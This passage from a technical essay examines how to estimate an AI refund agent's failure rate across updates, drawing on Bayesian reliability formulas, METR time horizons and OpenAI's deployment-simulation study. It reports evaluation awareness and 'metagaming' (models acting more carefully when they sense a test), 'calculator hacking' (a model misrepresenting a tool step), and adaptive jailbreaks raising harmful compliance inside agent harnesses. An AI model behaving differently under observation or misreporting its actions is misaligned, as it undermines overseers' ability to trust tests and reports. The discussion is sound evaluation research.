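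- P(*p*_A ≤ *ε*) = *θ*, where *ε* is a target well below the required limit *b*
- P(*p*_B ≤ *ε*) = *θ*
- P(*p*_B ≤ *p*_A) = φ

They set *b* at 0.001, *ε* at 0.0001, *θ* at 0.8 and φ at 0.9. They chose a high φ because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter, but they give no rule for deriving 0.9 from those percentages. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, they report that the lowest justified confidence that *p*_B is within the limit is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to about 120 summer ones, or roughly eight old scenarios for each new one.

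Salako, Strigini and Zhao had already solved the same problem in a form that an assessor can calculate by hand. When φ is greater than *θ* and *θ* is above one half, the worst case divides the assessor's belief among four possibilities:

| Old system or setting | New system or setting | Prior probability | With *θ* = 0.8 and φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the target *ε* | Meets the target *ε* | φ + *θ* − 1 | 0.7 |
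| Just over the limit | Just over the limit | φ − *θ* | 0.1 |
| Perfect | Just over the limit | 1 − φ | 0.1 |
| Always fails | Meets the target *ε* | 1 − φ | 0.1 |

A single clean demand on the old system eliminates the last row. After *n*_A clean old demands and *n*_B clean new ones, the lowest justified confidence that *p*_B is within the limit is *G* / (*G* + *H* + *K*), where:

- *G* = (φ + *θ* − 1)(1 − *ε*)^(*n*_A + *n*_B), for the case where both are good
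- *H* = (φ − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^(*n*_A + *n*_B), for the case where both are bad
- *K* = (1 − φ)(1 − *b*)^(*n*_B), for the case where only the new one is bad

The benefit of the old record levels off because *K* does not contain *n*_A. A long, clean winter record makes it very unlikely that the car is bad in both seasons, but only summer driving can rule out a car that is excellent in winter and bad in summer.

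With the inputs from the winter and summer example, this formula raises confidence from 0.827 to 0.847, a smaller gain than Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report. Their paper omits the proof, so the source of the difference is unclear. But the four possibilities in the table satisfy all three stated beliefs, so the true worst case cannot be higher than the confidence they produce. The lower figures are therefore safer to use. They imply that the winter record stands in for about 160 summer scenarios, not far from the published 120.

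Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work, so their example is closer to a retailer whose customers change than to one that edits its agent. But the formula also covers replaced software, provided the assessor can justify φ for the replacement.

### What the retailer would save

Suppose the retailer is 75% confident in advance that each version of its agent fails on at most 1 task in 10,000. With no old record, a new version needs 2,050 clean tasks to reach 95% confidence that it meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. A clean record from the previous version changes that number as follows:

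| Confidence that the update made the agent no worse (φ) | 1,400 clean old tasks | 2,800 clean old tasks | 14,000 clean old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,700 | 1,600 | 2,750 |
| 95% | 1,260 | 890 | 1,890 |
| 99% | 790 | None | 45 |

If φ is 90%, a week's record from the previous version reduces the number of tasks the new version needs by 350, but the new version still cannot qualify before the next update. If φ is 95%, it qualifies after 1,260 tasks, on the last day of its week in service. With weekly releases, reusing the old record therefore helps only if the retailer can justify a φ of about 95% or more, or can run realistic test conversations in parallel instead of waiting for customers.

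The last column shows that, counterintuitively, more good evidence about the old version sometimes makes the new one harder to accept. Salako and colleagues found the same effect in their driving example and explain it. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has only about a 25% chance of completing 14,000 without a failure, so a record that long starts to suggest that the old version was much better than its target. The stated beliefs don't rule out a very good old version followed by a poor new one, and the worst case gives that combination as much probability as those beliefs allow. It is therefore sensible to look for evidence that rules it out, such as a reason to think that an update of this kind cannot increase the failure rate by more than a certain factor.

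The retailer also cannot build up a long record by pooling records from many versions. If each weekly update has an independent 95% chance of making the agent no worse, the chance that none of ten updates makes it worse is about 60%. By then the oldest version's record provides little evidence about the newest one. A retailer that updates weekly can realistically use evidence from only the last version or two.

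### Where the confidence could come from

Salako and colleagues give several examples of evidence for φ, which vary considerably in strength. The strongest is an independent safety check added to an existing system. If the check can only prevent unsafe actions, the old system would also have failed on every demand where the new one fails. The retailer could come close to this with a program outside the model that blocks a second refund on the same order. Some doubt remains because an added safety feature can occasionally make matters worse. For example, the agent might respond to the block by issuing store credit instead.

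Removing a known defect is weaker evidence, since a repair can introduce a new fault. Salako and colleagues would base φ on how often similar repairs have reduced reliability. Most of the retailer's prompt edits are repairs of this kind, so its own update history is the obvious source for φ. Littlewood and Strigini applied the formula (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to a developer's past projects. Under this formula, the retailer would need a history of 18 updates with no deterioration to justify a φ of 95%, and 98 such updates, nearly two years of weekly updates, to justify 99%.

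But the retailer would also have to know that none of those updates had made the agent worse. If an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 5 in 10,000, the agent still has about an even chance of completing a week without a failure. The history therefore probably includes updates that made the agent worse without anyone noticing, and an assessor who counts every week without a failure as a success will overestimate φ.

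An assessor also has some reason to expect an improvement if the supplier builds the new system with a process that usually gives more reliable products. Salako and colleagues caution that this belief is about the two processes' products in general, and the new system could be an unusually poor result of the better process. A retailer that switches to a newer and generally more capable model is in this position.

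Salako and colleagues found that if φ is lower than θ, the worst-case confidence does not depend on φ. A retailer that is already 75% confident that each version meets its target therefore gains nothing from evidence that raises φ from 60% to 70%.

### The same models in different harnesses

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested a version of the assumption that an agent is no worse than before if the model inside it has not changed. They gave each of four GPT models 50 harmful chemistry requests, first on its own and then inside each of five harnesses built for scientific work, without changing the model's weights.

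The researchers presented the requests as written, in two reworded forms, and through an automated attack that adapts its requests to the model's answers. Three automated judges, all based on GPT-5.5, decided whether an answer gave harmful help. Except in the adaptive attack, they sampled three answers to each request and counted the request as a failure if any answer was harmful.

The effect of adding a harness ranged from a 20-point fall in harmful compliance to a 70-point rise, both for GPT-5.2. On direct requests, which kept their original wording, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% alone and on 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent. Two other harnesses raised its rate to 20% and 24%. Inside a fourth, STELLA, its rate stayed at 2%, and the other three models complied with direct requests no more often than they did alone. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 56% of requests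 alone and on 36% inside the CACTUS harness.

Harmful compliance rose in 54 of the 80 combinations of model, harness and type of request, fell in 15 and did not change in 11. If we treat each combination as a trial of the no-worse-than claim, the claim held in 26 of 80, or about a third. This is only a rough guide to φ, because all 80 combinations use the same 50 requests and a single request changes the rate by 2 points. But harmful compliance rose by at least 6 points in half of the combinations, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the pattern.

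Capability scores, which a developer might offer as evidence for φ, also failed to predict whether the model would keep refusing harmful requests. GPT-5.2 scored 62% on a set of 50 difficult science questions when used alone. Inside ChemToolAgent it scored 68% and complied with more harmful requests. Inside STELLA it scored 76%, with no increase in compliance with direct harmful requests.

Good results on plain requests also did not carry over to harder ones. No harness increased the compliance of GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, with requests in their original wording. Under the adaptive attack, its compliance rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%, depending on the harness. A developer who tested only the original wording would have concluded that all five harnesses were safe.

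Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of a harness cause these changes. When they switched off STELLA's memory or external tools, or Biomni's tools, compliance under the adaptive attack stayed far above that of the model alone. They recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or control logic changes.

The study is a limited guide for the retailer because it covers a single field of science, the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once per combination, and moving a model into a complete harness is a much bigger change than editing a sentence in a prompt. Its requests also came from people with harmful aims, while most of the retailer's customers are honest. Still, it shows that unchanged weights are a poor reason to assign a high φ.

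### Which changes could inherit part of a record

Of the changes retailers usually make, a wording edit with a pinned model (one whose exact version the retailer has fixed) is the best candidate for reusing old evidence. The old and new agents differ by only a few sentences, and the retailer may have a history of similar edits to consult. φ should be higher for an edit to the greeting than for an edit to the refund rules. It shouldn't be close to 100% for either, as Anthropic's experience with the cap on Claude Code's message length showed. With a φ of 90% to 95%, the previous week's record would reduce the new testing by between a sixth and two fifths.

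When an agent gets a new tool, the old evidence should be assessed separately for tasks that involve the tool and tasks that don't. Suppose the retailer gives its agent access to a courier's tracking system, which matters in a tenth of tasks. The old record contains no cases in which the agent could have misread tracking data, so for those tasks the count has to start from zero. A week without failures includes only 140 of them, which bounds their failure rate at about 2.1%. That could mean wrongful payments on 0.21% of all tasks, twice the limit, even if the agent makes no errors on the rest. For the other nine tenths, partial reuse of the old record is reasonable if the retailer first checks that the agent still handles them as before. The check is needed because the model will usually see the new tool's description on every task, including those that have nothing to do with deliveries.

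Almost none of the evidence from an old model should count for a new one. The retailer has no history of comparable changes to count, and general improvements in capability are weak evidence about wrongful refunds. The same caution applies to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. Training on refund conversations adjusts weights that the model also uses for everything else, so the retailer cannot assume that only the handling of refunds will change. In both cases, it can get direct evidence about φ by running the old and new versions side by side on the same tasks. It can also keep using the old case files as test material and the old audit procedure to catch wrongful payments, since neither depends on which model produced the answers.

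## Whether tests match the tasks the agent will meet

Running each new version of the agent on old case files overnight would remove much of the difficulty with weekly updates, but only if the new files include similar kinds of cases in similar proportions.

### One agent, two failure rates

Musa (1999) defines the operational profile as the complete set of a system's functions with the probability of each. In one of his examples, a telephone product called Fone Follower, answered voice calls for customers without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%. The profile also has to include occasional jobs, such as auditing part of the phone-number database, which StickyMinds' *more reliable software faster and cheaper* gives as an example of an operation.

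If tasks of kind *i* make up a share *w*ᵢ of all tasks, and the agent fails on a fraction *p*ᵢ of them, its overall failure probability is:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Suppose the refund agent never pays out wrongly on general questions, does so on 0.1% of returns, and does so on 1% of claims that a parcel never arrived. A courier strike then changes the mix of tasks:

| Kind of task | Wrongful payments | Share in a usual week | Share during the strike |
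|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0% | 80% | 65% |
| Returned goods | 0.1% | 15% | 15% |
| Missing parcels | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| **All tasks** | | **0.065% fail** | **0.215% fail** |

The agent's failure rate is within the 0.1% limit in a usual week but more than twice the limit during the strike, although nobody has changed the agent. A retailer that knows the failure rate for each kind of task can predict this, but the overall rate alone is not enough. The prediction assumes that missing-parcel claims during a strike are like those at other times, though news of the strike may well attract more false claims.

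### Limits on where the agent may work

Engineers of automated vehicles also define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself, such as certain types of road, speeds and weather. Unlike the profile, which describes how often each condition occurs, the domain limits the conditions for which the developer makes any claims.

Salako and Muhammad use much narrower "operational slices". Their example is driving at 10 to 15 metres per second through an urban junction with traffic lights, on a dry day, with one version of the software. In their illustrative log, a car that speeds up from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second leaves the slice for one decision and returns for the next. Only decisions inside the slice count towards its reliability estimate, which also assumes a stable profile within the slice.

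The refund agent's domain might be orders below 500 dollars from the retailer's own shop, with staff handling everything else. The tests then have fewer situations to cover, but something has to detect when a case is outside the domain. This is harder than measuring a car's speed, because a conversation that starts with a late sofa may end with a question about a concert ticket, and a program that sorts cases by topic will also make mistakes.

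### Why an agent has no complete list of tasks

Musa's definition requires a complete set of functions, so that their probabilities add up to one. The designers of a telephone product can list every function because they decided what the product does. An agent that accepts any message has no such list, and a general-purpose assistant is further from having one than a refund agent is.

The retailer can at least estimate how incomplete its list is. Suppose it sorts 3,000 past tasks into kinds and finds 60 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a chance of about 60 in 3,000, or 2%, that the next task is of a kind not yet seen. If the agent makes a wrongful payment on a tenth of those unfamiliar tasks, they alone produce wrongful payments on 0.2% of all tasks, twice the limit. The estimate depends on how finely the retailer divides its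 tasks. It also assumes that the mix of tasks is stable, so it will be too low if the retailer is about to start selling something new.

### Task length as part of the profile

Agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so a profile should record how long tasks take people as well as their subject. The best-known measurements are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation non-profit METR updates as it tests new models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

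An agent's 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, can be far apart. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. A company that assigned it two-hour tasks because of its "two-hour horizon" would see about half of them fail.

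Neither figure is close to the reliability that the retailer needs. If GPT-5's curve kept its shape, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute and the 99.9% horizon under two seconds. The second number is absurd, and METR says it does not report even a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to its choice of method and to any faulty tasks. Time horizons can show that an agent is unready for long tasks, but not that its failure rate on short ones is below 1 in 1,000.

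In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Its success rate at a given length therefore depends heavily on which tasks of that length a company has. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out, citing METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work, that the tasks also involve no other agents and seldom punish mistakes. A refund agent deals with people who may be trying to deceive it, and a mistake costs money at once.

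The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Moving an agent from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than moving it from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

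Newer models have much longer time horizons, but the measurements have become less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff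 considered none of the designs useful.

Results on real work support this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. Companies choose which tasks to give their agents, so the comparison with test results is not clean, but the data come from the kind of use that a release decision is about.

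### Replaying recorded conversations

If a tester cannot list an agent's tasks, the next best thing is to sample them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way of doing so at OpenAI. Deployment simulation estimates how a candidate model will behave by having it answer recorded conversations from an earlier deployment. It has five steps:

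1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet catalogued.
4. Fix a grading procedure for every known kind, including any just found, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
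5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real replies and compare the two sets of rates.

Choosing the graders before release and keeping them unchanged matters because a stricter or more lenient grader could make an accurate forecast look wrong or an inaccurate one look right. Unchanged graders can still be inaccurate, and the comparison will not reveal an error they miss both before and after release.

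Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models in the same series. They tracked 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine kinds of misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. They excluded conversations with file attachments and all traffic from enterprise customers and from the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. The study's error rates may therefore not apply to a retailer's agent, which would normally use the API.

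### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour. Where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses were on extremist content, where every model scored zero, so the tests gave no direction. The simulation's one miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall of about a third but the real rate rose by two thirds.

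The rates forecast by simulation also correlated with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times more common than others, whichever model is in use. In Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulated rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real ones, and using the previous model's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

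On average, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates no better than carrying the old rates forward, though it was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours. Williams and colleagues offer two reasons. Many rates barely changed between the models, and the simulation had a fixed bias that mattered most in those cases. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for 3 of the other 9. They stress the 11 with larger changes because large changes matter most for a release. But a forecast of "no change" will always do badly on cases selected because they changed, and a developer cannot know before release which cases those will be.

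The claim to have predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour in advance also needs some qualification. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, and revised them on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The first forecasts were more accurate than the existing tests on 7 of 9 kinds of harmful content, a margin that would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the methods were equally good. The revised forecasts were more accurate on 8 of 9, but the team then found errors in its own calculations, and correcting them reduced this to 6 of 9. Williams and colleagues report all three versions, none of which convincingly beat the old rates, and do not treat the last as confirmation.

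OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a general audience, gives the median forecast error as 1.5-fold. A retailer with a limit of 0.1% would therefore want a forecast below about 0.067%. The actual rate could still exceed the limit, because half of the errors are larger than 1.5-fold.

### The calculator error

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, on the rate of "calculator hacking". This is when a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the step as a search. The simulation forecast a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but the rate more than tripled to 35.2.

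Williams and colleagues traced this error by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations. Any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real behaviour must come mainly from the simulated environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' conversations with its replies to GPT-5.2's users, to isolate the effect of changing the conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves real users, and they have since fixed that difference.

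This is encouraging for OpenAI, which can repair its test software, but less so for anyone who wants to use the method on agents. The worst forecast was for a misbehaviour involving a tool, and agents do most of their work through tools.

The method did better at detecting calculator hacking, a behaviour that was new in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and it found the problem, as it would have done before release. They regard this as limited evidence because calculator hacking is fairly common and is the only new behaviour they know of from that period.

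Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical misbehaviour, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Edits to OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that testers should probably replay the most recent conversations available. A retailer that did this during a courier strike would get a forecast that was good only until the strike ended.

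### Evaluation awareness

Even realistic tests mislead if the agent behaves differently in them than in deployment. A model that detects it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave more carefully and so appear safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each finished conversation as a test or as real use. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading it.

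| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Traditional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The 5% of real conversations that the copy flagged as tests were mostly from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The copy flagged replayed conversations at almost the same rate, so there is little sign that it could distinguish them from real ones.

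Recognising a test does not always change behaviour. On the mathematics and science questions in the study, GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about its graders, although its copy identified nearly all of them as tests. Among the alignment tests, one about sabotaging safety research accounted for most of the 26.8%, and in several others the model made no statements of awareness. However, the monitors judged that such reasoning influenced the model's decisions far more in the alignment tests than in simulated deployments.

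These results are good evidence that replayed conversations reduce the problem. However, two of the three measures depend on the model writing down what it has noticed, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly. They also ran this comparison with GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations, whereas a candidate model would continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that those replies are not in its own style.

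The retailer should be wary of test cases that its staff invent, because invented customers tend to spell correctly, give their order number in the first message and stay on the subject.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Unlike a chat reply, which depends mostly on the text of the conversation, an agent's next step also depends on what its tools return, and the conditions those tools report have changed since the original conversation. If the retailer replays a March case in June without setting the date back to March, the agent may correctly refuse a refund because the return period has ended. Testing the candidate on live systems isn't safe either, because an untested version could pay out real money.

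Williams and colleagues addressed this by having a second language model simulate the tools. They tested the method by having GPT-5.5 continue about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4. The simulator could consult the original session, so it could return the same result if GPT-5.5 made the same tool call. It also had the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

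To check how realistic the results were, they showed a model based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all of them. When they replayed GPT-5.4 itself, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real sessions.

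The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so a more capable judge might still find differences. The researchers chose sessions with the complete state of the code available. The retailer may not have kept the equivalent, such as the contents of its order database at the moment of each refund. The original session also helps less when the candidate takes different steps. If the old agent never checked a courier's tracking page and the new one does, the simulator has to invent the page's contents, which may affect the agent's decision.

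### Conversations from somewhere else

Outside auditors and new businesses do not have recent records to replay. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024 from people using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was 2.44-fold, up from 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data. Using the public conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would show a given misbehaviour less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

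This loss is surprisingly small for conversations about two years old, which suggests that ordinary chat changes slowly. The result does not help much with agents, because WildChat contains chat, not long sessions of tool use. For a new retailer, the nearest equivalent would be another shop's case files, which could show roughly which failures are common. A 2.44-fold error is too large to support a claim about a limit of 1 in 1,000 unless the forecast is well below that limit.

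### Failures too rare to sample

A random sample contains few examples of rare events. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to detect it reliably. They assumed that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times among 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They chose this rate so that, with up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, the total chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The assumption about what the audit catches is the weak part of this calculation, and a single success in detecting calculator hacking does little to confirm it.

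OpenAI gives a lower figure, saying the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer behaviours, larger samples help only slowly. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but a service with a million conversations a day would produce one about every ten days.

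Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. In a random sample of 3,000 of the refund agent's tasks, about 150 concern missing parcels. If the agent fails on 1% of these, the sample will contain only one or two such failures, too few for a useful estimate. If the retailer instead replays 1,500 missing-parcel cases, it can expect about 15 failures. It then multiplies the measured failure rate by 5%, the share of missing-parcel cases in real use, to get their contribution to the overall failure rate. The method works only if the retailer knows beforehand which cases are risky.

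It also matters how many times each case is run. If a particular message leads to a wrongful payment in 1 reply out of 200, a single replay will almost certainly miss it, while 600 replays have about a 95% chance of revealing it. Williams and colleagues cite several papers on estimating rare behaviours, including *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025). Any forecast beyond the tested cases has to assume that a pattern found in them continues in untested ones, which is reasonable for more messages of the same sort but doubtful for messages of a new sort.

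Testers of automated vehicles have taken deliberate sampling further. Salako and Muhammad describe methods that generate dangerous traffic situations far more often than they occur on the road, then correct the results for this difference. These methods usually need a validated model of how traffic behaves, and nobody has a comparable model of what customers will write. Salako and Muhammad also cite an argument that, even for driving, tests based on chosen scenarios need a stronger statistical foundation for deciding when to stop testing and estimating the remaining risk.

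If the mix of tasks in the tests differs from the real mix, the overall failure rate can differ by at most the product of two numbers. The first is the share of tasks that would have to move from one kind to another to turn the test mix into the real one. The second is the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates of any kind. In the courier strike, 15% of tasks moved and the rates ranged from 0% to 1%, so the bound is 0.15 percentage points, which is exactly how much the failure rate rose. The agent's usual rate is 0.035 points below the limit, so it would stay within the limit after any shift of up to 3.5% of tasks among the kinds that the retailer has tested.

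### Tasks that no record contains

The same calculation leaves much less margin for new kinds of task, because their failure rate could be anything up to 100%. If every new task failed, the agent would exceed its limit once new kinds made up about 0.035% of its work, or 1 task in 2,900. Most new tasks will go better than that, but the old records do not show how much better.

People stop asking an agent for things it does badly, so its records contain few of the requests that a better version would attract. A low refund cap also keeps attempts at larger frauds out of the records. The old agent's replies also influenced what customers wrote next. If a customer repeated a question because the old agent answered it poorly, replaying that conversation tests the new agent on a second message that its own customers might never need to send.

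The study offers some reassurance, because the change in the conversations themselves caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. But both were chat models in the same product, released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For an agent, gaining a payment tool or becoming reliable enough for day-long tasks would be such a change.

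Testers therefore still need to write cases by hand, including hostile ones, for any new ability, even though the model may recognise them as tests. OpenAI presents deployment simulation as an addition to such tests rather than a replacement. The retailer also has case files from staff who handled many kinds of request before the agent did, a source that a chat company usually lacks. These files can supply realistic requests for larger refunds, although customers may write differently to a person than to an agent.

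Concert tickets are harder because neither the staff nor the agent has ever refunded one. The retailer can at first send ticket refunds to staff instead of the agent, then use the records of those cases to test the agent.

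## What to measure besides the failure rate

Tests that match real use can show how often an agent fails, but two agents with the same failure rate may need very different supervision. Suppose agents A and B each handle 90% of the retailer's cases correctly. A always fails on orders that arrived in several parcels, which make up the other 10%. B has a 10% chance of failing on any case each time. If the retailer runs every case eight times, A gets 90% of them right all eight times, while B gets only about 43% right all eight times (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43).

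The retailer can send split orders to its staff and let A handle the rest alone. It cannot divide the work this way with B, because every case carries the same risk. But it can reduce B's errors by having B decide each case three times and following the majority, which raises B's success rate from 90% to 97.2%. Five decisions raise it to 99.1%. Voting does not help A, which makes the same mistake every time. It helps B only if errors in separate runs are independent and the retailer holds back the payment until the vote is complete.

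Researchers measure repeated success with pass@*k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k*, the share that it solves every time. With *k* = 8, A scores 90% on both, while B scores almost 100% on pass@8 and 43% on pass^8. Neither measure replaces the failure probability per demand, which is 10% for both agents.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to measure such differences. The researchers, at Princeton University, took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which lists their newest results for 15 agents.

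| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | Same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Same sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Success when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
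| | Prompt | Success when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Accuracy of the stated confidence overall | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

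OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where possible.

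Success rates on the tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

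The size of this gap depends partly on the scale. An agent that improved from the bottom of the tracker to the top would remove about 76% of its failures and 58% of its shortfall in reliability, a smaller contrast than the raw scores suggest. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that progress in reliability, though slower, is not necessarily slow, since extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years. They doubt the trend will continue, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

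### A correction to the consistency score

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task *K* times and records the share of successes, *p̂*. The task's score is:

(2*p̂* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

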